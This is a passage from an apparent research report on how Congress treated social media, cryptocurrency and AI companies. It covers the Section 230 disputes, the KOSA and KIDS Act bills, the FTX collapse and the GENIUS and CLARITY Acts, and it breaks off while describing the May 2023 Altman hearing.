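Over the next three years both parties attacked the companies, often in the same hearing, but for opposite reasons. Democrats generally thought that platforms left up too much content, including false claims, foreign propaganda and incitement, while Republicans thought that they took down too much, especially from conservatives.

The House antitrust hearing of July 29, 2020, was meant to be about monopoly. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said that Americans should not "bow before the emperors of the online economy". Jim Jordan, the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, instead used his opening remarks to say that large technology companies were "out to get conservatives". Representative James Sensenbrenner asked Zuckerberg about a restriction on Donald Trump Jr.'s account, and Zuckerberg replied that this had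 probably happened on Twitter.

The same hearing included some of the best scrutiny of the period. Jerrold Nadler, the House Judiciary Committee's chair, confronted Zuckerberg with emails from 2012 about buying Instagram. Facebook's finance chief had listed possible motives, including to "neutralize a potential competitor", and Zuckerberg had replied that this was part of it. The FTC sued over the purchase that December, and a federal judge ruled for the company in November 2025. A bill that grew out of the inquiry would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products. It cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee 16 to 6 in January 2022 but never reached the Senate floor.

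The split was clearest on October 28, 2020, when the Senate Commerce Committee questioned the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter about Section 230. Twitter had just blocked links to a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son. Cruz asked Twitter's Jack Dorsey, "Who the hell elected you?" Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, said the real problem was that the companies were "leaving too many dangerous posts up".

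Both presidential candidates in 2020 wanted Section 230 repealed. Biden had said so in January. In December, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill partly because it did not repeal the section, and Congress overrode the veto. After rioters attacked the Capitol in January 2021, the platforms suspended Trump. Republicans saw the suspensions as confirming their complaint that the platforms censored conservatives, and Democrats saw the attack as confirming theirs that the platforms let dangerous content spread. At a House hearing in March, Representative Mike Doyle asked the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter for a yes or no on whether their platforms bore some responsibility for the attack. Twitter's Jack Dorsey said yes, with a qualification, and the other two would not give a one-word answer.

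Both parties disliked Section 230 but disagreed on what should replace it. Most Democratic proposals narrowed its protection for hosting users' posts, so that people could sue over harmful posts that a company left up or promoted. Republican proposals tended to narrow its protection for removing posts, so that users could sue over removals. A company subject to both changes would risk a lawsuit whether it kept or removed a disputed post. Full repeal would probably have led companies to delete more posts, the opposite of what Trump wanted.

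### Children and China, 2021 to 2024

Harm to children gave the two parties a shared complaint about social media. On October 5, 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had copied thousands of internal documents, told a Senate subcommittee that the company's products "harm children, stoke division and weaken our democracy". One internal slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook fairly objected that the figure described only girls who already reported such issues, but this was a poor defense of the product. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, spoke of a "Big Tobacco moment". Four months later, he and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), whose central provision is a duty of care toward young users.

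China was the other shared complaint. When TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on March 23, 2023, its Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, told him at the outset, "Your platform should be banned." She said this before he had testified, which makes it hostility in the strict sense, although there were serious grounds for worrying about Chinese ownership. About a year later, on March 5, 2024, members introduced a bill requiring TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it barred from American app stores. TikTok urged users to call their representatives, the calls flooded congressional offices, and the committee approved the bill 50 to 0. The House passed it on March 13, eight days after its introduction. A revised version became law on April 24 as part of a foreign aid package.

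The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, days before its deadline. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020 and had since joined it, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the pause. A sale to a group of mostly American investors closed in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping just under a fifth. Both chambers had passed the law with large majorities, but the president's change of attitude delayed its effect by a year.

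Five chief executives, three of them under subpoena, appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee at the child-safety hearing of January 31, 2024, where Graham told Zuckerberg he had blood on his hands. Senator Josh Hawley asked Zuckerberg whether he had apologized to the families sitting behind him, some holding photographs of their children, and Zuckerberg turned and apologized. Senator Tom Cotton repeatedly asked Chew about links to the Chinese Communist Party, and Chew repeatedly answered that he was Singaporean. But Cruz held up an Instagram screen that warned search results might contain child sexual abuse material and offered a button to see them anyway, and he asked Zuckerberg what he had been thinking. The question was angry but rested on evidence, so it counts as scrutiny under the coding rules.

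KOSA then came close to passing Congress. In July 2024 Wyden and Paul were blocking unanimous consent, though a Wyden aide spoke of progress in talks, according to Communications Daily's *Wyden and Paul Maintain Roadblock Against Schumer on Kids' Bill* (2024). Wyden had written Section 230 with Cox, and Paul had defended Apple in 2013. Both distrusted government power over speech long before the hostile years, and neither joined the general change of mood. Paul said the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, could use floor time instead. Schumer did, and on July 30 the Senate passed a package containing KOSA by 91 to 3, with Wyden, Paul and Mike Lee opposed.

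*Blackburn, Blumenthal, Schumer, Cruz, Castor Celebrate Overwhelming Senate Passage* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, called the bill the first major reform of the industry since 1998. That was premature, since the House had not voted. Some House Republicans feared that the duty of care would lead platforms to suppress conservative opinion, and House leaders never brought the bill to the floor. In December Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed it. Hagen (2024) reported that Blumenthal hoped support from people close to Trump would keep the bill alive if time ran out. The bill expired in January 2025.

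### Two moods at once, 2025 and 2026

In August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that Biden's officials "repeatedly pressured our teams for months to censor certain COVID-19 content". In January 2025, he ended the use of outside fact-checkers in the United States at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and attended Trump's inauguration with other technology chiefs.

Republican hearings increasingly adopted that version of events. In October 2025 Cruz, by then chair of the Commerce Committee, held two hearings on how "Uncle Sam" had "jawboned" technology companies, or informally pressured them, into silencing Americans. Five years earlier Cruz had treated Dorsey as the censor. Now he mainly blamed the government and treated the companies more like its victims or weak-willed accomplices. Democrats answered that the Trump administration did the same thing, and pointed to the Federal Communications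 Commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, who had threatened broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Cruz had also criticized Carr for that. Republicans were still complaining about lost speech, and blaming the government for it did not mean they trusted the companies again.

Senators were as angry as ever with Meta over child safety. In September 2025, former Meta researchers testified as whistleblowers at a Senate hearing (CT Mirror, 2025). Senator Richard Blumenthal said they had documented how Meta "suppressed, blocked, obstructed, and censored research" into harm to young users (WSHU, *Blumenthal renews calls for a vote on Kids Online Safety Act*, 2025). In the spring of 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found against social media companies, and Senator Marsha Blackburn called a hearing to argue that the verdicts required federal action. On the same day, May 13, her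 office announced that OpenAI had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (*Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

Zuckerberg had better access in Washington than the hearings suggest. A photograph with Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows him in the Capitol on March 26 after a meeting in the office of Thune, now the Senate's majority leader. The subject of the meeting is not public. In June the White House reportedly helped Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai avoid a Senate Judiciary hearing on child safety, and their companies were to send lower-level executives instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech CEOs reportedly spared from Senate hearing on child safety*.

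The White House did not side entirely with the companies, though. In July, Trump reportedly met Republican senators to discuss an AI package that would include the Senate's version of KOSA (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

### The two child-safety bills and the Meta settlement

By then the House had its own bill. It passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on June 29, 2026, by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill's version of KOSA omits the duty of care and would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on harms such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol.

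The difference matters most for harms that involve no crime. Suppose a 14-year-old watches a few dieting videos, the app recommends hundreds more, and she develops an eating disorder. Under the Senate bill, the company must "exercise reasonable care" in designing such features to mitigate certain mental health disorders, among other harms, according to CT Mirror's report on the committee vote. A regulator could ask whether a careful company would have built the recommendations that way. The House bill's main list covers violence, exploitation and illegal sales, so the same case would be much harder to bring.

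Critics of the Senate approach reply that nobody can say in advance which lawful videos cause eating disorders, and that a cautious company would remove support groups along with dangerous advice. Supporters answer that without a duty of care, companies will go on as before. Blackburn and Blumenthal called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, also objected that it covered fewer platforms (Casper, *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

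Pre-emption was another difficulty, but a late compromise between the House committee's leaders lets states pass stricter laws, including ones with a duty of care. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated it, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". The compromise partly answers the senators' complaint, because states could add what the federal law left out, but it does little for children in states that do not act.

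Neither chamber had resolved the matter when state attorneys general reached a settlement with Meta in late August. According to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026), Meta will pay the states up to $18 billion and, for ten years, change how Facebook and Instagram treat young users. The settlement contains no duty of care, but it is more precise than either bill and stricter on age checks.

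| | Senate bill (KOSA) | House bill (KIDS Act) | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in design, to mitigate a defined list of harms | "Reasonable policies" on certain harms | Specific limits, such as a default two-hour limit for teens and no notifications at night or in school hours by default |
| Which users count as minors | Those the platform "knows" are minors | The same word, with a different legal standard of knowledge | Meta must verify age |
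| Personalized feeds | Young users can opt out | Young users can opt out | Young users can opt out |
| Companies bound | Platforms the bill covers | Platforms the bill covers | Meta only |

Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican working on a separate data-consent bill, argued that Congress still had to act. "A settlement binds one defendant, but it sets no standard for an industry," she said. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of the settlement, thought the attorneys general were getting through litigation what they could not get through legislation, and worried that lawmakers would treat the terms as a wish list. The agreement imposed more detailed duties on the company than Congress had in eight years of questioning its founder.

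### Where the bills stand

In May, Cruz promised parents that KOSA would become law by the end of 2026, according to the suicide-prevention charity SAVE (*Senators Ted Cruz, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar & Richard Blumenthal Joined Survivor Parents*, 2026). His committee approved the bill by voice vote on August 5 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). Blackburn told the committee that the bill had 75 co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast (*Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills*, 2026).

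On September 30 its supporters sought unanimous consent, and Paul objected. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt to censor the internet* (Ibrahim, 2026) quotes him warning of "a Pandora's box of unintended consequences". He had used almost the same words on the Senate floor in July 2024, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). The bill has 75 co-sponsors, well above the 60 votes that cloture requires, so Paul can only delay it. For most of the fall, that was enough to keep it from passing. The Senate left for the midterm elections. After members returned, *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (Political Wire, 2026) quoted a year-end list from Politico on November 30 that included defense, farming and college athletics but not children's online safety.

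Even if the Senate voted, its disagreement with the House would remain. Voters still seem interested, since in October both parties' nominees for the Senate in Texas were campaigning against social media's effects on children, according to CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans*. "I am angry at the United States Congress for its inaction," Senator Richard Blumenthal told campaigners, in remarks published by his office.

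The measures that passed mostly avoided the argument over speech. The TikTok law concerns who owns an app. The REPORT Act of 2024 widened companies' duty to report the sexual exploitation of children. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. It gives platforms 48 hours to remove such images after a victim's request. Civil liberties groups warned that people would misuse these requests to remove lawful material, but only two House members voted no. Agreement between the parties and the chambers on a narrow remedy better explains why these three bills passed than hostility toward the companies does, since that hostility was at least as strong behind KOSA, which did not pass.

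| Measure | Became law? | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Yes, February 8, 1996 | In force, with an exception for sex trafficking since 2018 |
| FOSTA-SESTA | Yes, April 11, 2018 | In force |
| Repeal of Section 230 | No | Trump's veto of the defense bill over the issue failed on January 1, 2021 |
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act (self-preferencing by large platforms) | No | Cleared a Senate committee in January 2022; no floor vote |
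| TikTok divestiture law | Yes, April 24, 2024 | Upheld by the Supreme Court in January 2025; sale closed in January 2026 |
| REPORT Act | Yes, May 7, 2024 | In force |
| Kids Online Safety Act, first attempt | No | Passed the Senate 91–3 on July 30, 2024; expired in January 2025 without a House floor vote |
| Take It Down Act | Yes, May 19, 2025 | In force; platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process |
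| KIDS Act | No | Passed the House 267–117 on June 29, 2026; not passed by the Senate; expires January 3, 2027 |
| Kids Online Safety Act, second attempt | No | Cleared committee on August 5, 2026; Paul blocked quick passage on September 30; expires January 3, 2027 |

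## Cryptocurrency: welcome, rejection and return

Congress's attitude toward social media companies took about twenty years to sour and has only partly recovered. Between December 2021 and July 2025, Congress welcomed cryptocurrency firms, rejected them and welcomed them again. These firms sell digital tokens such as Bitcoin, which people own and transfer through shared online ledgers called blockchains, and run exchanges where customers trade them. If a token counts as a security, like a share, the SEC can require its issuer to publish detailed accounts and the exchange to register. If it counts as a commodity, like wheat, it falls to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller agency that regulates futures contracts and has little power over ordinary buying and selling.

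### The hearing of December 2021

On December 8, 2021, executives of six crypto firms testified before the House Financial Services Committee. One was Sam Bankman-Fried, the 29-year-old founder of FTX, an exchange that by his account handled about $15 billion of trades a day. The crypto market was close to its peak. Representative Al Green said it had grown from about $500 billion to $3 trillion in a year.

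The House Financial Services Committee's official transcript, *Digital Assets and the Future of Finance* (2022), contains plenty of deference to the witnesses, most of it from Republicans. Pete Sessions told the panel, "I am in favor of what you do." Roger Williams compared the witnesses to Babe Ruth. Warren Davidson said he felt as if he had just spoken to Steve Case, the co-founder of AOL, in 1990. Patrick McHenry, the ranking member, asked whether his colleagues knew enough about the technology to debate it, and recalled an English law that required someone to walk in front of early cars with a red flag.

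Tom Emmer asked Bankman-Fried how FTX protected its spot market (ordinary buying and selling, not futures) from fraud. Bankman-Fried described identity checks and surveillance software. Emmer said it sounded as if FTX was "doing a lot to make sure there is no fraud or other manipulation" and thanked him. In substance this was deference, because Emmer took the answer as proof. A strict coder would still leave the turn unlabeled, since Emmer asked for a relevant fact.

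Cindy Axne, a Democrat, learned more by asking whether the SEC or the CFTC oversaw the exchange on which FTX's American customers bought Bitcoin. "Currently, neither of them," Bankman-Fried said. So the spot market that Emmer praised had no federal market regulator. Axne said she was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and asked whether more regulation would help the industry. Bankman-Fried said it would.

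Green asked about the danger of a bubble. Bankman-Fried replied, "We have never had customer losses, clawbacks, or anything like that," and praised the software that monitored traders' positions around the clock. Evidence at his 2023 trial showed that FTX had exempted his own trading firm, Alameda Research, from the limits that applied to other customers and had let it draw on customers' money. No member could have known that in 2021, but a question Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez asked Coinbase might have led to Alameda if someone had put it to Bankman-Fried. She pointed out that, according to Coinbase's published rules, the company traded its own money on its exchange, although its witness, Alesia Haas, had told the committee that it did no such trading. Haas explained that Coinbase bought some crypto each month as an investment and did not actively trade it.

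Brad Sherman, the Democrat most opposed to the industry, got Haas to concede that a customer could buy $100 of Bitcoin, sell it two days later at the same price and get back about $94. He also complained that the committee was hearing only from chief executives "with their lobbyists, their PACs, and their power". (A PAC, or political action committee, raises and spends money on elections.)

The committee had been much less welcoming to a similar idea from a company it distrusted. Facebook proposed a digital currency called Libra in 2019, and Maxine Waters, the committee's chair, reminded the 2021 panel that Facebook suspended the project after the committee held hearings. Bankman-Fried had no such record to answer for. He and the others had also prepared for the hearing. The Digital Chamber, an industry group, had spent weeks meeting committee members beforehand, and its *House Financial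 Services Hearing* (2021) reported that some in the industry were surprised to meet curiosity and even encouragement instead of indignation.

### The bill that Bankman-Fried backed

On August 3, 2022, Democratic senators Debbie Stabenow and Cory Booker and Republican senators John Boozman and John Thune introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It went to the Agriculture Committee, which Stabenow chaired. That committee oversees the CFTC because futures trading began with crops. Representative Bill Foster had told the 2021 witnesses that dividing financial markets between two agencies, and so between two sets of committees, was "one of the original sins of Congress".

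The bill would have created a legal category of "digital commodities" that included Bitcoin and Ether, the two largest tokens, and given the CFTC exclusive power over trading in them. Diamond and Cobb (2022), in *New Bill Proposes CFTC Should Regulate Spot Digital Currency Markets*, note an exception for tokens that people use to buy goods or services. Trading platforms would have had to register, prevent abusive trading and protect customers' assets, according to Thomson Reuters. In 2022, FTX's American exchange operated mainly under the kind of state licenses that money-transfer companies hold. Under the bill, a federal agency could have checked whether the exchange held the Bitcoin its customers had bought.

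Boozman argued in the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Stabenow, Boozman, Booker, and Thune Introduce Legislation to Regulate Digital Commodities* (2022) that a patchwork of state rules could not protect people from fraud. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the bill would give the CFTC more power and the SEC less.

Bankman-Fried helped shape the bill, and the head of one industry association called him and FTX its "driving force", according to Fortune (2022). He had also met the CFTC's chair, Rostin Behnam, ten times about a separate application. He was a large political donor whose disclosed donations went mostly to Democrats, and he later said he had given about as much to Republicans without disclosing it.

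FTX collapsed in little more than a week. In early November 2022 a report on Alameda's finances alarmed customers, who rushed to withdraw their money. On November 8, the day of the midterm elections, Bankman-Fried agreed to sell FTX to its rival Binance, which backed out the next day. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing.

Within minutes of the announced sale of FTX to Binance, industry insiders said the bill was dead, according to The Block's *Bankman-Fried’s priority crypto bill ‘dead’ after FTX sells to Binance*. A week later its sponsors still planned to go ahead, but CoinDesk's *The ‘SBF Bill’* (2022) had already labeled it with Bankman-Fried's initials. The Block's *Senators moving forward with SBF-backed bill after FTX collapse* reported that Boozman promised to re-examine whether the bill's safeguards were strong enough. The bill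 never reached a committee vote.

FTX's collapse ended the bill's chances in that Congress and made it harder to revive, even though the failure of an unregulated exchange would seem to strengthen the case for regulating exchanges. The bill's best-known advocate was now suspected of fraud, so senators had reason to wonder what he had wanted from it. Rivals in the industry already disliked the bill, some because they feared it would outlaw services that run on software without a company in charge. In August the fund directors' group MFDF had judged in *Senators Introduce Digital Assets Legislation* (2022) that no crypto law was likely to pass before the Congress ended in January, so the bill would probably have expired even without the collapse.

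### Rejection, 2022 to 2024

The first Senate hearing on the collapse, on December 1, was mild. Behnam, the only witness, said the CFTC could have prevented the failure if Congress had given it more authority, according to American Banker's *CFTC's Behnam urges lawmakers to build on Stabenow-Boozman crypto bill*. His claim was only partly convincing, since most of the missing money was at FTX's offshore exchange in the Bahamas, but LedgerX, the one FTX business with full CFTC registration, still had its customers' money. Morgan Lewis' *Congressional Hearings on FTX Collapse May Lead to Crypto Regulations* (2022) found that senators mostly supported Behnam and laid little blame on the agency.

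The anger came later that month, at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on December 13. Bankman-Fried was due to testify again, but Bahamian police arrested him the evening before. John Ray, who had taken over FTX to manage its bankruptcy, called the case "old-fashioned embezzlement". Sherman said his colleagues should not think of Bankman-Fried as one snake in a crypto Garden of Eden, because crypto was "a garden of snakes". McHenry wanted to separate Bankman-Fried's conduct from the industry, and Emmer blamed the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. Members of both parties condemned Bankman-Fried, but they disagreed about the technology much as they had a year earlier. A jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

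Regulators' resistance to crypto firms lasted longer, and it had begun before FTX failed. The SEC sued Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, in December 2020, during Trump's first term. Gensler, whom Biden appointed in 2021, expanded the agency's crypto enforcement unit from 30 posts to 50 in May 2022. After FTX failed, the SEC brought more cases and sued larger companies. In June 2023 it sued Binance and Coinbase, accusing each of running an unregistered securities exchange and Binance of also misleading investors.

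The argument was about how to apply a 1946 Supreme Court decision, *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Under the *Howey* test, a deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Gensler said the test was clear and most tokens met it. Haas had also said the law was clear, at the 2021 hearing, but he had argued that tokens were not securities. Brian Brooks, a former banking regulator who then ran a crypto mining company, compared the test to telling truck drivers to be generally safe without setting a speed limit.

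Courts gave each side some support. In July 2023 a judge held that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions but not when it sold to the public through exchanges. The next month a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not justified its refusal to let a fund hold Bitcoin directly, and in January 2024 the agency approved several such funds. Two months later a different judge let most of the case against Coinbase proceed.

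Crypto firms called all this hostility. Lawsuits are closer to scrutiny because a judge can examine them, and the Coinbase ruling suggests that the SEC's case against the company had substance. But Coinbase had asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for the industry, and the SEC explained its refusal so briefly that an appeals court later ordered it to give a fuller explanation. Coinbase could reasonably complain that it had asked how to comply and was sued instead of getting an answer.

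Banking regulators were also wary. In January 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies warned banks that issuing tokens or holding them on open networks was very probably unsafe. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote privately to more than twenty banks asking them to pause or hold back on crypto projects. In March 2023 two banks that served many crypto firms, Silvergate and Signature, shut down.

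### The 2024 elections

In late 2023 a group of crypto firms and investors began building up a super PAC called Fairshake. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake had two sister committees, one for each party. Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money. Together the three committees spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections, and their advertisements rarely mentioned crypto.

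Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running in California's Senate primary. It spent about $10 million against her, and she came third. It then put about $40 million into Ohio, where the Republican Bernie Moreno was challenging Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was the industry's most powerful critic in Congress. It also spent about $10 million each supporting two Democrats, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin all won.

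Brown would probably have been in trouble in Ohio even without any crypto money, because Trump carried the state by eleven points. Brown did far better than his party's presidential candidate, losing to Moreno by less than four points. With a margin that small, $40 million could in principle have made the difference, but total spending on the race approached half a billion dollars. Porter was behind in her race, and her main Democratic rival, Adam Schiff, was much better funded. Roughly nine in ten of the candidates Fairshake supported won, but many were already safe.

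The spending may have mattered more to politicians who were not its targets. A member of Congress can't know whether Fairshake's spending caused Brown's defeat, but can see that opposing the industry may bring $40 million of advertising on subjects other than cryptocurrency.

Trump called Bitcoin a scam in 2021, but at a Bitcoin conference in July 2024 he promised to fire Gensler on his first day back in office. That fall his family launched a crypto business, World Liberty Financial.

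### Return, 2025

Gensler resigned as Trump took office. Within days the SEC set up a task force to write crypto rules and withdrew accounting guidance that had made it costly for banks to store customers' tokens. On February 27, 2025, it dropped the Coinbase case. The SEC said it did so to help reform its approach, not because of any view of the merits. The law it had sued under had not changed. It dropped the Binance case in May. Trump's choice for chair, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry, as NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) noted.

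In early February the Senate Banking Committee and a House subcommittee held hearings on "debanking", in which banks close or refuse accounts. The House subcommittee used its hearing's title to accuse the Biden administration of putting crypto "in the crosshairs". Crypto executives told members that banks had cut them off, and the FDIC released its letters to banks about crypto. Its acting chair, Travis Hill, said they showed that banks' requests had almost always met with resistance. The letters prove that supervisors discouraged banks from offering crypto products, but not that banks were ordered to close crypto firms' accounts, which is a more serious charge. Elizabeth Warren, now the Senate committee's ranking member, agreed that debanking was a real problem but pointed out that the administration was dismantling the agency that handled consumers' complaints about it.

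Congress then passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in May, when a motion that needed 60 votes failed 48 to 49. They did so partly because World Liberty had issued its own stablecoin, which an Emirati state-backed fund was about to use for a $2 billion investment. After further negotiation, 16 Democrats helped end the filibuster. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30 on June 17 and the House passed it 308 to 122 on July 17. Trump signed it on July 18.

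The law has these main provisions:

- Only licensed issuers may issue payment stablecoins in the United States. They can be subsidiaries of banks or other companies, and those with less than $10 billion of coins outstanding can choose state supervision if the state's rules match the federal ones.
- For every dollar of coins, the issuer must hold a dollar in cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets. It must publish what it holds every month.
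- Issuers may not pay interest to holders, and must follow laws against money laundering.
- Holders have first claim on the reserves if an issuer goes bankrupt.
- A licensed stablecoin is neither a security nor a commodity.

The law takes full effect by January 18, 2027. It restates that ethics laws bar members of Congress and senior officials from issuing stablecoins while in office, but it did not stop the president's family business from issuing them.

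### Price, scandal, money and the change of administration

| Date | Bitcoin price (approximate) | SEC chair | Action in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | $50,000 | Gensler | Friendly House hearing |
| August 2022 | $23,000 | Gensler | Senators introduce the bill Bankman-Fried supported |
| December 2022 | $17,000 | Gensler | Angry hearings on FTX |
| July 2023 | $29,000 | Gensler | House committee approves a stablecoin bill and a market bill |
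| May 2024 | $69,000 | Gensler | House passes the market bill 279–136; both chambers vote to cancel the SEC's accounting guidance, and Biden vetoes the measure |
| July 2025 | $118,000 | Atkins | GENIUS Act becomes law; House passes the CLARITY Act 294–134 |

Falling prices alone did not turn Congress against crypto. By August 2022, Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its peak value and several lenders and tokens had failed, yet four senators introduced a bill that month that much of the industry could accept. Rising prices probably helped crypto regain support in Congress, since they gave crypto firms more money to spend and gave more voters gains to protect. Politics also affected the price, and Bitcoin climbed from about $69,000 to more than $100,000 in the month after Trump's election.

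Scandal changed attitudes fastest, but mainly among people who were already doubtful. Just over eight months after FTX collapsed, the House Financial Services Committee approved two crypto bills with some Democratic votes. By then Republicans controlled the House, and the committee's chair was McHenry, whose views had hardly changed since 2021. Part of the apparent swing in Congress was therefore a change in who chaired committees.

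Those 2023 votes came before Fairshake spent anything, so its campaign money can't explain them. The money may partly explain why 71 House Democrats voted for the market bill in May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, but by then Bitcoin's price had more than doubled and the courts had ruled against the SEC on Bitcoin funds. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors influenced the vote.

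The change of administration best explains what the agencies did. The SEC reversed itself within six weeks of the inauguration, before the new Congress had voted on any cryptocurrency measure. The change of administration explains less about Congress, where both chambers had voted against Gensler's accounting policy while Biden was still president.

### Overdue clarity or capture by donors

Supporters of the 2025 turn say that Congress finally gave the industry the rules it had requested for years. In December 2021, the industry was already asking for much of what is now in the GENIUS Act. Denelle Dixon, who ran the foundation behind the Stellar payment network, asked the House committee that month for full reserves, regular disclosure, a choice of state or federal supervision, and a statement that payment stablecoins are not securities. Biden's advisers had just proposed that only insured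 banks should issue stablecoins. Dixon said that went too far, and the 2025 law does not impose that limit.

Critics of the same history say the industry paid for an election and then got what it wanted. They point to the lawsuits the SEC dropped or paused, above all its fraud case against the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. Sun invested tens of millions of dollars in World Liberty, and in February 2025 the SEC asked a court to pause his case. No public evidence shows that the investment caused the pause, and the agency was dropping or pausing many crypto cases at the time. But the president's family profited from an industry whose regulators he appoints, which is a conflict of interest whatever the SEC's motives were.

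Both accounts can be partly right because they fit different events. The stablecoin law imposes real requirements, its ideas predate the campaign money, and 102 House Democrats voted for it. Capture better explains the abandoned cases, particularly the one against Coinbase. A judge had already let most of the SEC's claims in that case go forward, and the agency dropped it without disputing them.

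The Senate's vote against taking up the CLARITY Act suggests that donors do not simply control Congress. The bill would divide crypto between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share, which critics had also objected to in the 2022 bill. The industry and Trump both wanted it, but on September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking it up. Nearly all Democrats voted no, as did a handful of Republicans, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Opponents thought its rules were too lenient. Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase had argued before the vote that even people who hate crypto "should want it regulated", NPR reported.

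In October Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican who has worked on crypto bills for years, accused Democrats of rejecting protections for customers' funds. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) pointed out that the Senate had voted only on whether to take up the bill. The bill was still pending then and will expire on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate acts first. Any successor bill would go before the new Senate, in which Democrats won a majority in November.

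Banks and exchanges now look to the SEC and the CFTC for the answers Congress did not give, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). They are likely to welcome the answers they get under Atkins, but a later president could appoint an SEC chair who shares Gensler's views.

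## Artificial intelligence: from the 2023 welcome to the hearings of late 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for rules that could stop a company, including his own, from releasing a product, whereas crypto executives in 2021 had asked for rules that would help their industry grow. Senators received Altman warmly, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI.

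### The hearing of May 2023

Altman testified to Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee on May 16, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by a software clone of his own voice. Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies.

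Several senators saw the hearing as a chance to avoid repeating with AI what had happened with social media. Lindsey Graham described a mother who complained to an app three times that other users were bullying her child, got no answer, and could not sue after the child killed herself. "Do you all agree we don't wanna do that again?" he asked. Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, recalls that nearly everyone in the room seemed to agree on regulating AI without delay. Graham's fury at Mark Zuckerberg eight months later is consistent with his position at the hearing, because he blamed social media companies for past harm and hoped AI companies would help Congress prevent a repeat.

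John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, suggested that many members of Congress did not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and damaging the technology. He asked the witnesses which rules they would adopt. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke the licenses he favored, and audits by outside experts. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. He offered to send names when Kennedy asked whether he knew of other people who could do it.

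Kennedy may have been half joking, but taken literally, the exchange is a clear case of deference, since a senator was asking the head of a company to help pick its regulator. Kennedy also asked a good question, whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman said that his pay covered his health insurance and that he had no equity in OpenAI, and nobody pursued the answer. Marcus later complained that Altman had left out an indirect stake, held through the startup investor Y Combinator.

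Blumenthal quoted a warning Altman had once written about superhuman AI and said he supposed Altman had been thinking of jobs, so Altman talked about jobs. Altman did not say that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" until Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman still had not named his worst fear.

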